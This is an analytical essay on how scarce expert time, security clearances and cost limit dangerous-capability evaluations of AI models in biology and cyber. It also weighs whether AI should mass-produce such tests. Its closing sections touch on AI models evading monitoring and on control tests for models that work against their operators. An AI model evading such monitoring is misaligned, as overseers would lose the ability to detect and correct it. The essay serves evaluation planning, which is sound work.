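Another way to gauge the supply is to count the experts test makers have recruited. SecureBio found 68 virologists to write its Virology Capabilities Test and 15 specialists for BioTIER. BioSecBench-Refusal had 14 specialists, the pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) had 15, and Anthropic brought in more than a dozen to red team Opus 4.6. That makes about 125 experts, though some may be counted more than once, and the total leaves out anyone who works only inside a government.

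People who can work in both the public and private sectors are especially rare. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held in March for people from government, the armed forces, universities and companies. It describes a "near absence of human capital" between the two sectors, which is where someone who tests a company's model for a government has to work. It also notes that the US government has stood down several of its biosecurity institutions. Some of their staff may now be free to help developers, though they would probably lose touch with current intelligence.

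There are good counts of the cyber profession as a whole, but almost no good counts of the people who attack systems for a living. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) reports that about 143,000 people work in the field in Britain, and that the shortfall has dropped from 11,100 people in 2023 to 3,800. In a 2024 survey of cyber staff in the EU by the professional body ISC2 (2025), roughly 4% described themselves as penetration testers. The same share in Britain would be about 5,700 people, but ISC2 didn't design the survey for that calculation, and only some penetration testers could build a convincing cyber range.

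The general shortage of cybersecurity staff has eased, but the shortage of particular skills has grown. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. A quarter said their organisations had put underqualified people into roles as a result. ISC2 stopped estimating the worldwide shortfall in staff because its respondents cared more about skills than headcount. Hiring more people with general cyber training would therefore do little for an institute that needs range designers.

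Money is part of the problem. AISI advertises the job of building its cyber ranges at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top grade, a technical allowance of £73,475 makes up more than half the pay, which suggests that the basic civil service salary of £71,525 wouldn't attract the right people. AI developers and security firms want the same people, and AISI's salary range doesn't show how much more they would pay. In the ISC2 survey, 30% blamed skills shortages on being unable to find the right people, and 10% on finding them but being unable to afford them.

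### Waiting for clearance

An expert who needs a security clearance may wait most of a year for it. An initial Top Secret clearance for a US contractor takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The background investigation takes 97 of those days, and the decision that follows takes 126.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the time taken to investigate people for high-risk posts, including Top Secret ones, fell from 157 days to 60. But the 60-day figure excludes the decision stage and the slowest 10% of cases, and it covers a wider group than contractors. If the 97-day and 60-day figures described the same people, the slowest tenth of investigations would average (97 − 0.9 × 60)/0.1, or about 430 days. Scientists may be especially likely to be in that tenth.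 According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, investigators may examine foreign contacts and travel, and many academic biologists have plenty of both.

About 80% of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, but a new expert may still have to wait for the full decision before seeing classified material.

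The number of pending investigations also rose, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the US financial year. The main US civilian cyber agency was reported in September to have roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency that runs most of the background checks hopes AI will help, and one official wants it to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The contractors' figures suggest that the biggest saving would have to come from the final decision, which a person still makes.

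In Britain, the vetting service aims to process 85% of applications for Developed Vetting, a high-level clearance, within 95 days. The employer then makes its own decision, for which the nuclear regulator, ONR, allows itself up to another 95 days, according to its *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the vetting service met its deadline in only 7% of cases in April 2022 and 54% that November. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in April that the service now meets its targets, but declined to release detailed figures (*Defence*).

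Borrowing someone who already has a clearance is much quicker. Within the US Department of War, accepting such a person takes about two days. However, an unresolved security alert on the person's file can block the move, and contractors have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts.

### What one assessment costs

Very few developers or test makers publish a figure for expert time. The table lists the biological exercises for which at least some of this information exists.

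| Exercise | Experts | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's exploration of GPT-5.5 | 3 | About 22 |
| The B3 pilot by Ackerman and colleagues | 15 | 250 to 500, assuming five minutes per reading |
| Anthropic's trial of novel biological work with Opus 4.6 | 20, plus graders | Up to 400, before grading |
| Anthropic's red teaming of Opus 4.6 | More than a dozen | Not published |
| CAISI's red teaming of Opus 4.6 | Not published | Not published (it lasted one week) |

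If a dozen red teamers each spend two days on a model, they work about 190 hours in total. Adding a set of long answers like B3's brings the total to between 440 and 690 hours, and adding a trial like Anthropic's instead brings it to about 590. So 600 expert hours is a reasonable estimate for one model in one field, though it rests on a guess about the red teamers.

A founding member of UK AISI claims to have led a much larger effort, described on the grant-seeking website Manifund as "the world's largest AI safety evaluations programme", with about 200 researchers and 12,000 person-hours. That averages 60 hours each, or about a week and a half of full-time work. The description doesn't give the number of models, the period, or how many of the 200 were domain experts. The claim is worth following up because, if most of them were specialists, the programme would be a useful example of how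 to get a little time from many experts.

The only published breakdown of an evaluator's time is in AISI's advert for a cybersecurity engineer. The planned split is 60% designing and developing evaluations, 30% infrastructure, and 10% research and communication. Nobody has measured whether the work follows this plan. The job also combines engineering with expertise, so the 60% isn't all expert judgement.

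### Two limits on what AI can add

Let h be the share of all the work that only experts can do, and suppose AI makes the rest s times faster. If the original work took one unit of time, the expert part still takes h and the rest now takes (1 − h)/s. So:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If experts do a fraction h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster, the speed-up for the whole job can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. For example, if experts do 20% of the work and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster.

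Under this formula, if AI took over all the infrastructure and writing in the job AISI advertised, h would be 0.6 and the engineer could work at most 1.7 times as fast. If AI also did half of the design and development, which includes a lot of ordinary coding, the limit would rise to 3.3 times.

A developer that can't find enough experts faces a different limit:

capacity = expert hours available / expert hours per assessment

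When a shortage of experts limits how many assessments a developer can finish, automating work that experts never did doesn't raise that number. Suppose an assessment takes 3,000 hours, of which experts do 600. If AI did the other 2,400 hours, only a fifth of the work would be left for people, which would help a developer short of engineers. But if the engineers were already waiting for the experts, the developer would finish as many assessments as before.

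Many organisations will face a shortage of engineers and a shortage of experts, one after the other. If engineers have 60,000 hours available and each assessment takes 2,400, they can finish 25, even if there are enough experts for 50. Halving the engineering time per assessment raises the total to 50, which is the experts' limit. After that, better AI tools for harness code save money but don't increase the number of assessments.

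Suppose 100 experts can each spare 300 hours a year, about eight working weeks, for a total of 30,000 hours. Suppose also that each assessment takes 600 hours of their combined time, and that 40% of this is clerical work: formatting questions, sorting answers, chasing missing marks and writing up notes.

| Situation | Expert hours per assessment | Assessments a year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do everything | 600 | 50 |
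| AI does the clerical 40% | 360 | 83 |
| Experts also spend 60 hours checking the AI's work | 420 | 71 |

The checking removes more than a third of the gain, and 240 hours of checking would remove the whole gain. So the gain depends on the AI producing work that experts can check quickly.

The 40% saving is probably too generous for many assessments. In the B3 pilot, ordinary software already assigned the answers in random batches, ensured that no expert received the same one twice, collected the grades and checked for gaps. An assessment that relies on a trial can't save 40%, because the participants' hours are the measurement. If participants accounted for 400 of the 600 hours, AI could save at most 200, or a third, and only by doing all the red teaming and grading too.

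### How soon the gain runs out

The number of assessments needed is the number of developers times the models each releases times the areas tested. Five developers that each release five models a year, with every model tested in biology and cyber, need 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 assessments, which is what the experts could manage without AI. With one more developer and one more release from each, the total is 6 × 6 × 2 = 72, one more than the 71 the experts could manage with AI's help. Testing the original 25 models in a third area as well, such as chemical weapons, would take 75 assessments.

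Five releases a year is a reasonable assumption, since Anthropic reached it in 2026. Some evaluators want more than one test per release. Ackerman and colleagues suggest rerunning B3 before releasing each new iteration of a model, with a rule fixed in advance for stopping the release if its grade falls. If developers tested two versions of all 25 models in full, demand would double to 100.

The gain disappears once demand has grown by a factor of 600/420, or about 1.43. That takes about 19 months if the number of assessments needed rises by 25% a year, and about six months if it doubles every year.

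Some fields reach the limit sooner than others because experts aren't interchangeable. A penetration tester can't fill in for a virologist, and a virologist may know little about the bacteria in B3. A developer has to do the calculation separately for each specialism, and the scarcest specialism limits how many complete assessments the developer can finish.

### Ways to raise the limit

The table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline of 420 hours and 71 assessments. The assumptions are invented, so the reasons behind each result matter more than the numbers.

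| Measure | Assumption | Assessments a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse tests | 120 of the 420 hours go on building tests, and each test serves four models instead of one | 91 |
| Sample the marking | 150 of the 420 hours go on marking, and an autograder cuts that by 58% | 90 |
| Reserve experts for borderline models | Every model gets a 60-hour first look, and 40% go on to the full assessment | 132 |
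| Pool experts across developers | Hours go to whichever developer needs them | 71 instead of 54 |
| Train more experts | 20 new people give 300 hours each, and each takes 60 hours of an existing expert's time | 83 |

Reusing tests takes the least expert time of these options. SecureBio's tests can already serve several threat models, and B3 should stay useful for longer than most because it has no published answers for a model to learn from. A test can be reused until it saturates, but any mistake in it affects every developer that relies on it.

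Developers could also reuse some of the marking. In the B3 pilot, answers to 124 questions crossed the stricter of two thresholds for overall risk. Experts could start with those questions when testing a new version of the model, and an AI could pick out other answers that differ greatly from the previous version's. The experts would still need to read a random sample of the rest, because a stronger model may give dangerous answers to questions that the old one handled poorly.

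Having experts mark a sample of the answers, then using their marks to correct the autograder's average, saves only marking time and works only where the autograder is usually right. Combined with reuse, it would cut an assessment to about 244 hours and allow about 123 assessments a year, more than twice the original 50.

Reserving experts for borderline models gives the highest capacity in the table, but it is also the easiest option to get wrong. It works when a short first look can clear a good share of models. In virology, it can't clear any of the leading models because their scores are already too high. If every model went on to the full assessment, the first look would only add 60 hours, and capacity would fall to about 62, below where it started. Developers should therefore use this approach only for smaller models and close relatives of models that experts have already examined.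 They should also write down beforehand what counts as borderline, because otherwise a company in a hurry to release a model will be tempted to decide that it isn't.

Developers that pool their experts waste fewer of the hours they already have. Suppose five developers each have 6,000 expert hours, enough for 14 assessments. Two of them need six assessments each, and the other three need 20 each. Working separately, they finish 54 of the 72 assessments they need, and about 7,000 expert hours go unused. With a shared pool, they finish 71.

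Some pooling of experts already happens through the Frontier Model Forum and the US government's TRAINS Taskforce, and specialist firms such as SecureBio serve several developers. Buchanan and colleagues credit the US national security laboratories with connecting government and industry, and the two-day transfers within the Department of War suggest that lending cleared staff is far more practical than clearing new ones. The obstacles are commercial secrecy and a loss of independence. When several developers share a supplier, as they did with Irregular, one mistake can spoil all their tests. Developers may also want the experts in the same few weeks, and pooling can't fix that unless some of the testing is finished early.

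Training takes longest, although the delay differs greatly between fields. AISI lists a penetration tester with a year's experience who has designed challenges as a suitable candidate, and Britain produces about 6,000 cyber graduates a year. The virologists who wrote SecureBio's test averaged nearly six years of research experience. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, argues that the field's "primary constraint at the moment is people" and lists new ways in, such as BlueDot's relaunched biosecurity course and Pivotal's biodefence fellowship. The post is about biosecurity as a whole, and a short course won't teach anyone to spot a protocol that would fail in the lab. But it might produce people who can apply a list of indicators written by a cleared expert, which would still reduce the scarcest group's workload.

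### Should AI mass-produce the tests?

The founder who described the AISI programme wants AI agents to build tests on a large scale. The founder argues on Manifund that tests are difficult to build, and that as models solve harder tasks, people may not be able to write new ones fast enough. The founder thinks AI is now good enough to speed up the work but not yet good enough to evade monitoring, so there is only a short time in which to do it. Mass-produced tests and defences would then allow more time for research on making AI safe. The project won a grant in 2025, and the plan was to try scaffolded agents, further training of models and simple tools.

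Published results on cyber environments support part of this. Based on the figures in CVE-Bench, people would have needed between 1,560 and 7,488 hours to build the 312 environments that Luo and colleagues ended up with. Inspecting all 499 claimed successes at half an hour each, including the 187 faulty ones they threw out, would have taken about 250 hours, a small fraction of that time. Much of the work that AI replaced needs security skills, so automating it raises capacity as well as speed.

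The remark about monitoring now seems less convincing, since nobody noticed the 2026 break-ins for months. No one was watching those runs, and an organisation that ran a hundred times as many tests would have far more runs to watch.

Nobody seems to have replied directly to the proposal. The closest is Ackerman and colleagues' argument for open questions whose answers experts have to read. On this view experts are in short supply, so a thousand more questions from an AI would only give them more to check. Another concern is that questions an AI drafts from biology papers would not cover storage, transport or delivery. Participants in the Livermore workshop gave these as part of the reason they expected a usable weapon to remain too difficult for individuals and small groups.

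A little statistics makes the objection sharper. Suppose a model would pass half of the questions in a test, and the test's subject matter is slightly wrong, so that the score is off by 10 percentage points from what a well-chosen set would show. The typical total error, with n questions, is:

error = √(0.25/n + 0.1²)

The error falls only from about 11.2 points with 100 questions to 10.0 with 10,000, because nearly all of it comes from the choice of subject. More questions help only if they cover something the old ones missed, and deciding what that is takes scarce expert judgement. For example, Jiang and colleagues' agents built many cyber ranges, but the ranges were repetitive.

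The proposal and the objection are mostly about different tests, though. The founder's examples are cyber ranges and tests of whether safeguards can contain a model that works against its operators, and software can often confirm that such a test works. Ackerman and colleagues write about bacteria. In cyber, mass-producing tests will probably be worthwhile, as long as specialists choose the types of network and inspect a random sample of the tests.

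Programs can't confirm most answers in biology, so the money is better spent on experts' time to read what models write and find subjects the tests have missed. But experts' knowledge is limited too. The Livermore participants had no good explanation for why almost nobody has used biological weapons, and they weren't sure whether adversaries' intentions are secrets that somebody knows or mysteries that nobody does. If nobody knows them, hiring more cleared experts won't help, and developers will have to set their thresholds without knowing what attackers want.
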